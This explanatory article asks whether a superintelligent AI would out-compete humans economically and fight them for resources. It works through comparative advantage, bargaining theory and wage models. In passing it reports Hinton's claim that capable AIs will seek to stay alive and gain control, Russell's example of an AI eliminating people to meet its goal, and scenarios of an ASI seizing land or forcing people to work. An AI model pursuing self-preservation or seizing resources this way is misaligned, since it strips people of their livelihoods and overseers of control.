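# Could an AI better than humans at everything be out-competed, and must it come into conflict with them over resources?

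## What the two questions ask

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that is more capable than humans at every task. Economists, theorists of war and researchers on AI risk have all asked how humans would fare alongside such a system. Some think most people could go on earning good wages, while others expect people to lose the land and energy they live on. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first question, about competition, is who would end up without customers and resources if humans and an ASI wanted the same ones. The second, about conflict, is whether they would fight over those resources or instead trade, bargain or leave each other alone.

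The premise is stronger than most definitions of advanced AI. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes general-purpose AI as systems that quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans can perform well. An ASI does better than humans in all of these areas, including nursing, plumbing and persuasion as well as mathematics. Russell also doubts that machines will pass humans at any single moment, because machines' abilities are so uneven. For example, a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. Real systems would probably be far ahead of people in many fields while still behind in a few. The thought experiment starts after that period, when humans no longer lead in any field.

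### Capability, cost and rival resources

An ASI can be better than humans at a task without being the cheaper choice for it. It has an absolute advantage in everything, meaning that it makes more of any good than a human could from the same inputs. But using it for a task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same computing time. An ASI may be both the world's best surgeon and its best chip designer, but an hour of computing spent on surgery can't also be spent on designing chips. David Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage, from the economics of international trade, builds on opportunity cost.

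*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of present-day AI, measures capability and cost separately. It gave AI agents a set of real freelance projects and reported an "automation rate", the share of projects that an agent completes at least as well as the human professional did. It also reported "autoflation", the fall in the price of the whole set when a customer picks the cheapest adequate worker for each project. If an agent does a project well but charges twice the human's fee, the automation rate rises but autoflation doesn't change, because the customer still hires the human.

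Land, energy and computing time are rival resources because one party's use of them prevents others from using them, unlike a mathematical proof, which any number of people can use at once. Most of the trouble between humans and an ASI would concern rival resources. A party is out-competed when it loses customers, inputs or its share of resources to someone else, with or without force. Conflict is narrower and means getting or keeping resources by imposing losses on the other side, for instance by seizing a power station or disabling a data centre.

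It also matters who the competitors are. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, March 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026), assumes that humans own the AI and collect its profits. The competition is then between people who live by their work and people who own machines. Theorists of AI risk usually treat the ASI as a competitor itself, with goals that may differ from its makers'. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, allows for both readings and treats whoever controls the AI as the second party if AI remains a tool. Much of the economics is the same on both readings, but what the stronger party wants has to be considered separately for each, because human owners need food and neighbours and an ASI might need neither.

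### Losing without a fight, and losing in a peace

A party can lose nearly everything through legal, voluntary trade. Suppose a region produces 100 units of energy a day. Its residents need 60 units to farm and heat their homes, and they have $120 a day to spend on energy. At $2 a unit, they can buy exactly what they need. Then an ASI arrives that can turn each unit into goods worth $10 and has a use for every unit on sale. It will keep buying until the price reaches $10. The residents' $120 then buys 12 units, a fifth of what they need to live. Residents who own power stations gain from the higher price, while those who have only their wages lose.

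Smith thinks markets have done something a little like this before. He cites the famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops may have made worse by using local resources to serve richer buyers far away. In the 2026 introduction to his essay, he says the main economic danger of AI is similar, in that it could absorb the land and energy that people need. He favours some legal limit on data centres for that reason.

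So the absence of violence is not evidence that humans have kept their share. And two parties who would both gain from trade may still fight, for example because one fears what the other will be able to do in ten years. Answering the competition question therefore doesn't settle the conflict question.

A negotiated peace can itself be bad for the weaker side. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and a deal only has to give each party more than that. Mohseni points out that the weaker party's disagreement point can be much lower than what it had before the two met. Suppose humans start with 100 units of resources and would keep 30 if talks with an ASI failed, because the ASI could take the rest or outbid them for it. Both sides would then prefer a deal that leaves humans with 40 units to no deal, and humans would lose 60 percent of their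 resources without a fight. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about history. He notes that the theory of trade did not guarantee Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

### Alignment, and why the AI in the puzzle is indifferent

Alignment is how much weight an AI's goals give to what is good for humans. Mohseni represents it as a number from 0 to 1. At 1 the AI acts only for human welfare, and at 0 it hands over resources only when it gets something back. The number describes what the AI reliably does, not what it feels. An AI can also have low alignment without malice. The danger Russell describes in *If We Succeed* comes from objectives that humans gave the machine but failed to specify completely. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell gave the example of a system that is told to prevent climate change and does so by eliminating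 the people who cause it.

Writers on the puzzle usually set alignment at zero, because a high value makes the puzzle trivial. If an ASI cares enough about people, it leaves them what they need, and it hardly matters whether human labour is still worth buying or whether courts can enforce contracts. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a September 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to some optimists who had argued that the solar system is so large that an ASI would have no use for Earth's small part of it. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this with the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, which comes to about $77. Arnault could easily give any stranger $77, but he generally doesn't because he has no particular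 wish to.

Yudkowsky then turns the argument round. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, and that is only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An ASI that wanted humans to live could manage it without a large solar system. An ASI that did not want this would still lose a little by sparing the light. The size of the solar system therefore contributes very little to the optimists' conclusion, and the ASI's wishes contribute almost all of it. (Whether an ASI would want to use all the sunlight in the first place is a separate matter, on which Yudkowsky has further arguments.)

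The assumption that an AI gives human welfare zero weight is a modelling choice. An actual system might give it some weight, though Yudkowsky doubts that developers know how to bring this about. The assumption is useful for examining how much trade, bargaining and law can do without any such concern for humans.

### Three hopes for peace

According to Mohseni, people who expect good relations with a far more capable AI give three kinds of reasons: humans will still be needed, AI will remain under human command or under a common law, or AI will care about humans. Proponents attach more conditions to these views than these brief summaries include.

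Smith is the best-known defender of the idea that humans will stay needed. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task and still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. His argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power. A shortage of energy would not be enough, since humans need energy too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that people will keep finding things to do for each other because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. That would protect human work only where the customers are human and have money to spend. Altman does not rely on this preference alone, and in the same essay he lists solving the alignment problem as the first thing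 to do.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that people lose bargaining power in both the labour market and politics when AI replaces them. He argues that they stay indispensable, and keep that power, when AI complements them by making their work more valuable. A fully automated economy could still share out its income, he writes, but the recipients would be badly placed to object if someone stopped the payments. An ASI can by definition replace a human at any task, so by his argument people would lose their bargaining power unless scarcity or human taste keeps them in demand.

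Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, stated the second hope plainly in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said AI systems "will be subservient to us" because humans set their goals and would have no reason to give them the goal of dominating. He argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social species and has nothing to do with intelligence, since orangutans are intelligent but lack the urge because they are solitary. He also said that if someone did build a badly behaved AI, better-behaved ones would take it down, as police do with criminals.

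Russell accepts LeCun's premise that humans set the goals, but he sees the danger in those goals, since a capable machine may take control as a means to a goal that has nothing to do with dominating anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent the methods behind current AI, expects the same. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He said of the plan to keep humans dominant over submissive machines, "That's not going to work" (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). LeCun may well be right that intelligence brings no love of power, but that would not settle whether a system seeks power as a means to some other goal.

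In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of the second hope that doesn't require humans to command the machines. He argued that humans and machines need shared laws more than shared values, and that people with no useful skills left could live on income from their property, like retirees in a foreign country.

Hinton puts his trust in the third hope. His example is a mother and her baby, the one case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he said in a 2026 talk in Toronto that developers must make AIs care more about humans than about themselves, and called this "the best I can do here, so far". Russell's proposal is more technical. He would build machines that must act in the interests of humans but are uncertain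 what those interests are. Such a machine has a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence about the interests it is meant to serve. Russell said in 2024 that nobody was yet ready to replace existing chatbots with systems of this type.

The third hope relies on changing the AI, which would remove the puzzle. The other hopes, which rest on usefulness, command or law, could work for an ASI with no regard for humans, and models of trade and bargaining can test them.

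### How close AI is to the premise

No existing system is better than humans at every task, though the gap has narrowed quickly. The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure because it tests AI on whole jobs that someone paid for. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Human evaluators compared each AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

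Thirteen months later the best published score was 41.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives that figure for the company's newest public model, released in November 2026, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The listed price for each unit of text the model reads or writes is a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. The cost of a finished project may not have fallen by a fifth, since models vary in how much text they read and write to complete a job.

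At a score of 41.3 percent, a client would still turn down more than half of the work or find it worse than the freelancer's. Even a score of 100 percent would not show that an AI is better than humans at everything, because an agent passes by equalling one hired professional, who need not be the best in the field. The index also leaves out physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's rank in search engines. Anthropic also reports that scores on a robotics test rose from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 to 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2, but that test takes place in simulation.

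Humans therefore still have an absolute advantage in much paid work. Today's wages and employment figures reflect that advantage, so they cannot show what would happen if humans lost it.

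## Comparative advantage when one party is better at everything

Smith's expectation that people will keep well-paid jobs rests on the theorem of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. David Ricardo published the argument in 1817, and economists still teach it with two countries and two goods. The mathematics is undisputed, but people disagree over whether the theorem's conditions would hold between humans and an ASI.

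### The theorem in hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky doubts that the theorem of comparative advantage protects humans, but his MIRI essay has a short example of it. The country of Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, for a total of 26. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, for a total of 50.

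Dividing each batch's hours by its size gives the time per item, from which we can calculate the opportunity cost of a hot dog.

| | Minutes per hot dog | Minutes per bun | Buns given up per hot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 36 | 16 | 2.25 |
| Sylvania | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |

Sylvania is slower at making hot dogs but gives up fewer buns for each one, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs and Freedonia has it in buns. If they trade at 2 buns per hot dog, Freedonia can get a hot dog by baking two buns in 32 minutes instead of making one in 36. Sylvania can get two buns by making a hot dog in 60 minutes instead of baking them in 80. If they swap 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, Freedonia bakes 60 buns and makes 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Each still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

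The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let F_h and F_b be the minutes Freedonia needs to make a hot dog and a bun, S_h and S_b the minutes Sylvania needs, and p the price of a hot dog in buns. Freedonia saves time by buying hot dogs if p × F_b is less than F_h. Sylvania saves time by selling them if S_h is less than p × S_b. Both conditions hold when p is between S_h/S_b and F_h/F_b, here between 1.5 and 2.25. Each ratio depends only on one country's own times, so it doesn't matter which country is faster.

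Smith writes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something. The one exception would be if Sylvania took exactly twice as long as Freedonia to make each good, because then the two fractions would be equal and neither country could gain from trade. That would be an odd coincidence, and with thousands of goods it hardly matters.

Suppose Freedonians become a thousand times faster at everything. In the time they take to make one hot dog, they could still make 2.25 buns, and Sylvania still saves five hours by trading. Freedonia's own work now takes 93.6 seconds without trade and 90 seconds with it. The theorem holds for any gap in ability, but Freedonia now gains only 3.6 seconds from this exchange.

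### Smith's case for human jobs

In his March 2024 Noahpinion essay, Smith begins with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because there is only one of him and typing would take time away from making deals. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, and a shortage of computing power would be the equivalent for AI.

His main example is a one-hour doctor's appointment. An AI doctor using a given amount of computing power would produce $1,000 of value in that hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI used it for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would therefore produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor gets the patient despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI doctor.

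Smith's figures also imply a limit on the human doctor's fee. An AI doctor has to charge at least what its computing power could earn elsewhere. If that is $2,000, the patient would lose money by seeing the AI, so the human can charge up to the full $200. If it is only $900, the patient could gain $100 by seeing the AI, so the human could charge no more than $100. At $800, the human could charge nothing. The doctor's income therefore depends on computing power remaining very valuable outside medicine.

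Many of Smith's readers objected that computing will become extremely cheap. He replies in an update to the Noahpinion essay that abundance can't defeat the argument, because more AI makes society richer and richer people want more of what AI produces. He argues that this raises the value of AI's best uses, and with it the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. He is forecasting that demand for computing will keep up with supply. That may turn out to be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, since extra wealth could also go into things that need little computing, such as land.

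*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like, each at a computing cost of 1. It has fourteen people, of whom six are coders, six are writers and two are coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others work together. Anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25, in the same units. Without AI, a coder or writer earns 4.15. With an AI about as good as the average person, that wage drops to 2.90, because the copies add to output and lower its price. With an AI that beats every human at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, the wage is 0.39, more than nine-tenths below its level without AI, though all fourteen people still have jobs.

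Imas and colleagues then let the AI pass humans in coordination too. The specialists keep their jobs in a small market, for the reason Ricardo gave, and the coordinators become unemployed. This result applies at the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not model human employment if the AI improves further. It also depends on how much people need to accept work. When they raised the value of staying out of work from 0.25 to 1 and improved only the AI's coordination, all twelve specialists lost their jobs at the same level of AI coordination ability. The AI in that run scored 4 at coding and writing, against 9 for a human specialist in their own field. People can therefore lose their jobs before AI is better than them at everything, if the minimum they will accept for work is too high.

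Smith's exception for energy would apply if energy were the only limit on making more computing power. In that case, he writes, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. He thinks other bottlenecks will prevent this, and cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something else must be making the factories more expensive.

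The blogger Steve Newman questioned this by email the same month. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he asked why an overlord who cared only about material wealth wouldn't get rid of people and put every spare resource into chip factories. He added that the high cost of these factories doesn't stop the world from building more of them, or from building the previous generation. Smith agreed, and said that whether such investment would remove the limit on computing power in the long run depends on the technology. They agreed that people will have plenty of work if the amount of AI is limited by nature or by a legal cap on the energy that data centres use, and that people wouldn't need jobs if the income from natural resources were shared out. Without any of these, they concluded, many people could become destitute, though Smith noted that this would also require AI to replace human skills across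 the board, as an ASI would.

Newman and Smith differ mainly over whether a serious natural limit will appear. Newman doesn't expect one, while Smith considers one possible and would otherwise create one by law. Neither treats the theorem as sufficient without a natural or legal limit.

### Copying the better worker

Freedonia has a fixed number of workers in the hot-dog example, but an ASI's workforce would not be fixed, since an owner with enough chips and electricity can run another copy. Yudkowsky objects that the example's arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist, and mentions horses, which lost their livelihoods to cars despite having a comparative advantage in something.

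It is less obvious why copying should hurt the weaker party. Suppose Freedonia can copy its workers, and an hour of a copy's labour costs $1. Competition pushes the price of a hot dog down to 60 cents and the price of a bun to about 27 cents. A Sylvanian who makes one hot dog an hour earns 60 cents, which buys 2.25 buns, more than the 2 in Yudkowsky's version. If the cost of a copy falls to one cent an hour, the Sylvanian earns 0.6 cents, but the price of buns falls in proportion, so the wage still buys 2.25.

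So copying doesn't reduce what Sylvanians can buy of the goods that copies make, but it can reduce what they can buy of other goods. If a room costs 10 cents for each hour worked and its rent doesn't fall, a Sylvanian could afford it at the old wage but not at the new one. Labour is the only input in the example, but real buns also need wheat, and wheat needs land. If copies need land too, even the price of buns may stop falling.

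Ricardo knew that his result depended on capital and workers staying in their own countries. In his chapter *On Foreign Trade*, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes both goods for itself, together they need 390 men. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they need 360. Ricardo then pointed out that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if English capital and workers moved to Portugal and made everything there, which on his figures would take 340 men.

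He thought this would seldom happen, because owners feared for capital they could not watch over and disliked leaving home to live under an unfamiliar government and new laws. He added that he would be sorry to see those feelings weaken. But such feelings would hardly restrain an investor choosing between a workshop with human staff and a data centre in the same town. If the investor moved money from the workshop to the data centre, the workers, who cannot turn into AIs, would be left with fewer tools. Comparative advantage would still determine which job they should do with the equipment that remained.

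### The cost of dealing with people

The theorem also assumes that arranging a trade takes no time or money. Countries that trade wine and cloth can usually ignore this, because their gains are much larger than the cost of a contract. But if a deal would save a party 3.6 seconds and take it a minute to arrange, the party will not make the deal.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his first reply to Smith, Newman argued that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, even before counting the time spent finding someone and agreeing on a price. People might also waste valuable inputs. He added that nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and few would put a human in a delivery van if AI drove more safely. A reader answered that AI would be too expensive for such work, because its owners would want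 to be paid as much as it could earn in research on fusion or disease. This repeats Smith's argument, and it is a good reply when human mistakes do little damage. When a mistake destroys a van or kills a patient, the AI may be the cheaper choice even at a very high fee.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) formally models how the cost of passing work back and forth can override comparative advantage. In the model, production is a sequence of steps. When an AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the output of the last one. Giving a middle step to a human breaks the sequence and adds another point where someone must check the AI's work.

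Suppose a firm has a task with three steps. The AI always succeeds at the first and last steps but fails at the middle step half the time. A person can do the middle step in 10 minutes, and checking any AI output takes 15. Considered alone, the middle step should go to the human, since the AI would need two attempts on average and 30 minutes of checking. But if the human does it, someone must also check the AI's first and last steps separately, which brings the total to 40 minutes. If the AI does all three steps, someone needs to check only the final output, which takes 30 minutes on average over two attempts. The firm therefore gives the AI the middle step, even though the human has the advantage in it.

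Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on how people use AI at work. They compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. For most occupations they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence is a correlation, and it comes from present-day systems whose work people still have to check. An ASI might need no checking, in which case a person in the middle of a sequence would mainly add delay.

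These costs won't rule out every trade. An ASI could explain a task once and have people repeat it a million times, or post a price for a finished good and let people work out how to make it. The surviving work would probably come in large, separate pieces that people can do with little supervision, which excludes many of today's office jobs.

People also need time to find out where their advantage lies, whereas in Ricardo's model workers move from wine to cloth at once and at no cost. Smith himself worries that medicine could shift to AI for ten years and then back to humans once AI had more valuable uses, by which time the medical schools would have closed.

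### Being left alone as the fallback

Both countries gain from trade compared with making everything themselves. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, mainly argues that this comparison only makes sense if each party can refuse to trade and be left alone. Horses never had that option, because they did not own themselves. The post also describes an imaginary dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour and could use comparative advantage to identify it, but would also decide whether the Portuguese lived well or badly.

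The author disagrees slightly with Yudkowsky about the Native Americans. Ricardo's model implies that Europeans could have been better off trading with them and leaving them their land than having no contact, but it leaves open whether Europeans could have gained more by taking the land. The author reread the post a year later and still thought that the conditions for mutual gain would probably not hold with an ASI, which could take people's resources or force them to work.

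If humans kept enough land, energy and tools to support themselves, the theorem would imply that they could go on trading with one another as they do now, and deal with the ASI only when it offered something better. Nobody would need a job that an ASI wanted done. But the theorem assumes that humans own these resources and gives no reason to expect that they would keep them.

Even if Sylvanians can always bake for themselves, the theorem does not determine how much anyone earns. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off. At 1.6 buns, Sylvania gets 24 buns for its 15 hot dogs, bakes the missing 6 itself and saves only one hour instead of five, while Freedonia saves 2.6 hours. As long as Sylvanians have ovens and flour, their hourly earnings can't fall below 1.5 buns, because they would stop selling hot dogs and bake for themselves.

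The theorem also does not guarantee survival. If a Sylvanian needs the equivalent of 3 buns an hour to stay alive, every price in the range is too low, and trade only reduces the shortage. Ricardo's countries were both feeding themselves before they traded, so the question did not come up.

The model of comparative advantage doesn't address whether one party will seize the other's resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the human trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers. But the AI could make 500 videos if it took the energy the human uses to make one.

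### Would humans have anything to sell?

People who doubt that an ASI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this comparison underestimates what ants could offer. They could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, digging tunnels for cables or looking for leaks inside walls. People couldn't steal most of these services, since killing a colony would get them only its dirt and some crumbs.

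Grace estimates what it would cost to hire an ant colony as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million eats 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Ants might want more than that to give up foraging, so she allows $5 a day. In return, the colony could perhaps clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, which she estimates is roughly 70 grams a day for a 1.5-kilogram animal, and she guesses that the cafeteria's daily crumbs weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. The figures are rough, but the ants would still be good value if she were wrong by a factor of two or three.

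In her view, people can't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes earlier. An ASI could talk to humans, and humans can keep agreements, so these obstacles would disappear. Even a small shared vocabulary would be enough for trade. If people could tell ants that they'd get a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

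Critics reply that talking to animals has rarely led to trade with them. Dogs understand rewards, and some animals can learn to exchange tokens for food. Their owners still breed, train and command them, and a guard dog's meals don't depend on the value of what it guards. This weakens Grace's explanation, though perhaps less than it first appears, because a dog, unlike a human, can't negotiate terms or understand a year-long contract.

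The larger difficulty, which Grace concedes, is that ants can do things humans can't, such as walk through a narrow pipe to clean it, whereas humans would have no such absolute advantage over an ASI. They would have to rely on comparative advantage alone, selling work that the ASI could do better but is too busy to do. Grace accepts that humans may at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. She doubts only that this must happen at the same moment that AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to have niche uses for a while.

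How much an ASI would pay for that work depends on its other suppliers. Yudkowsky compares the plan of buying sunlight from an ASI to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would buy it only if the cookie were worth more than $77 to him and he couldn't find a cheaper one. An ASI could look for a cheaper supplier or build one. If a purpose-built machine could do a person's job using less land and energy than the person needs to live, the ASI would have no reason to hire the person at a living wage.

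Grace notes that even an unskilled creature can be paid to stay away, as ants could be paid to leave a kitchen. But a householder will pay them only if that costs less than poison, so the price depends on a threat and has little to do with comparative advantage. The ants in her cafeteria example can earn more than their keep, because a million of them need only two kilograms of food a day and their work is worth more than that. A human worker needs farmland, a home and fuel, which are much harder to pay for by doing work that an ASI can do better.

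## How humans could be outbid for land, energy and computing power

Most people pay for land and energy with their wages, and competition from AI could lower those wages while raising land and energy prices. Suppose a translator earns $160 a day and spends $100 of it on rent, food and heating. If AI becomes able to do a day's translation with $20 of computing, clients won't pay her more than $20, and other jobs will pay no better because AI can do those too. AI companies and factories staffed by AI also outbid farmers and tenants for land and electricity, which raises the cost of her necessities from $100 to $130.

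Each part of this story could go differently. Her wage depends on how much computing it takes to replace her and what that computing could earn elsewhere. The price of her necessities depends on whether anyone can produce more of the scarce inputs. If she owns her home and some shares in data centres, she may even end up better off.

### What it costs to replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages settle once AI can do every kind of useful work and the supply of computing keeps growing. His model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only has to match people and may need a lot of computing to do so. An ASI would get more work out of the same computing, so it would be a tougher competitor.

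If L people and Q units of computing go into a job, together they produce L + Q/α units of work, where α is the computing that AI needs to do as much as one person. An AI therapist might need an enormous amount of computing to make up for not being human, but Restrepo still treats the job as possible for AI. For physical work, a unit of computing also includes the energy that runs the machines.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The amount of bottleneck work must grow with the economy, or its price will rise without limit. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science are likely examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while everything else grows, without its price rising without limit. Crafts, hospitality and design may be examples. As computing becomes abundant, AI takes on all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing an essential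 job would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with humans.

This seems to conflict with Ricardo's model, in which each country specialises in one good. But Restrepo points out that a large enough country makes both goods and so sets their relative price. The same thing happened in the hot-dog example when Freedonia could copy its workers.

Once AI does some of every kind of work, a person's work is worth as much as the computing it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all workers, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. A worker's wage is A times the computing needed to replace them at whichever of their tasks needs the most. If a unit of computing produces $30 a day and replacing a bookkeeper takes 5 units, the bookkeeper earns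 $150 a day. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people can still pay badly, because companies would automate it unless the wage was lower than the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

In this model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even though wages don't. Suppose 100 such bookkeepers do the work of 500 units of computing, and the economy also has 500 actual units. Labour then receives half of all income. When the supply of computing reaches 499,500 units, labour receives 0.1%, though each bookkeeper still earns $150.

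Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21. Even at the lower estimate for a brain, eight billion brains would perform 80,000 times as many operations as those computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to replace a person, labour would keep a large share of income for some time, but an ASI might need far less. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the contribution of human brains negligible.

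The fall in wages could be gradual or sudden. If companies know how to automate a job but have too little computing power, they automate it slowly, and workers move to other tasks as pay declines. If companies have plenty of computing power but don't know how to automate the job, pay can drop as soon as someone finds a method, because workers lose the premium they earned for a skill that nothing else could supply.

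Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small cross-section of them moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce output worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. A competitive market arranges production so that no such move can raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones, though individual workers can still lose.

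As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone must compete with the AI economy for them. Suppose 1,000 people in the zone produce $100,000 a day on land they rent for $20,000 a day, which leaves each of them $80. If AI companies offer $90,000 a day for the land, the zone has to match that, and each person has $10 left. If the 1,000 people own the land, they can refuse the offer and keep $100 each.

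Restrepo expects such losses to be limited. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and he shows that the sum of wages and rents would still rise. But someone who rents a home gains nothing from higher rents.

### Short of machines, then short of land

Matthew Barnett made a more pessimistic argument in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI. He starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output is A × L^a × K^b. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is now the general level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, wages are proportional to (K/L)^0.3.

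AI that can replace people adds to the labour force, L. If it makes L a hundred times larger and capital stays the same, wages fall by a factor of 100^0.3, or about four, so a wage of $160 becomes about $40. Barnett thinks labour could outgrow capital for a while, because the world's computing doubles every few years and nobody could double the US railway network that quickly. But AI workers would also build factories and improve technology. If capital grows a hundredfold too, the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, returns to its original level, and so does the wage.

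Land can't grow this way. Suppose output is A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where W is a fixed amount of land whose owners receive a tenth of all income. The table shows how the wage and the rent, which both start at 1, change when labour and capital grow together.

| Change | Wage | Rent per hectare | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital grow 100-fold | 0.63 | 63 | 1/100 |
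| The same, and technology improves 10-fold | 6.3 | 631 | 1/100 |
| Labour and capital grow 10,000-fold | 0.40 | 3,981 | 1/10,000 |

Wages fall slowly when measured in ordinary goods, and better technology can easily make up for the fall. But the amount of land a worker can rent collapses, and better technology doesn't prevent this because it raises wages and rents by the same factor. A worker on 6.3 times the old wage can buy far more manufactured goods but can rent only a hundredth as much land. Whether that worker can afford to eat depends on whether farms can feed people from a hundredth of the land.

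Barnett accepts that innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but he doubts that it can do so forever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects that once innovation slows, conditions will return to those before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth on limited farmland kept most people close to the subsistence wage, the lowest pay a person can live on.

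In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. AI workers would remove that floor, because they would keep working as long as their pay covered their electricity and hardware, which could cost much less than a person's food and housing. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These personal estimates don't come from the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to hire people.

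Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the race between automation and capital. People remain scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, that is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Above this threshold, there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, so some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, and every worker earns what a machine earns. In one simulation with these proportions, total wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and they drop by about 85 percent even though people still do some tasks that no machine can.

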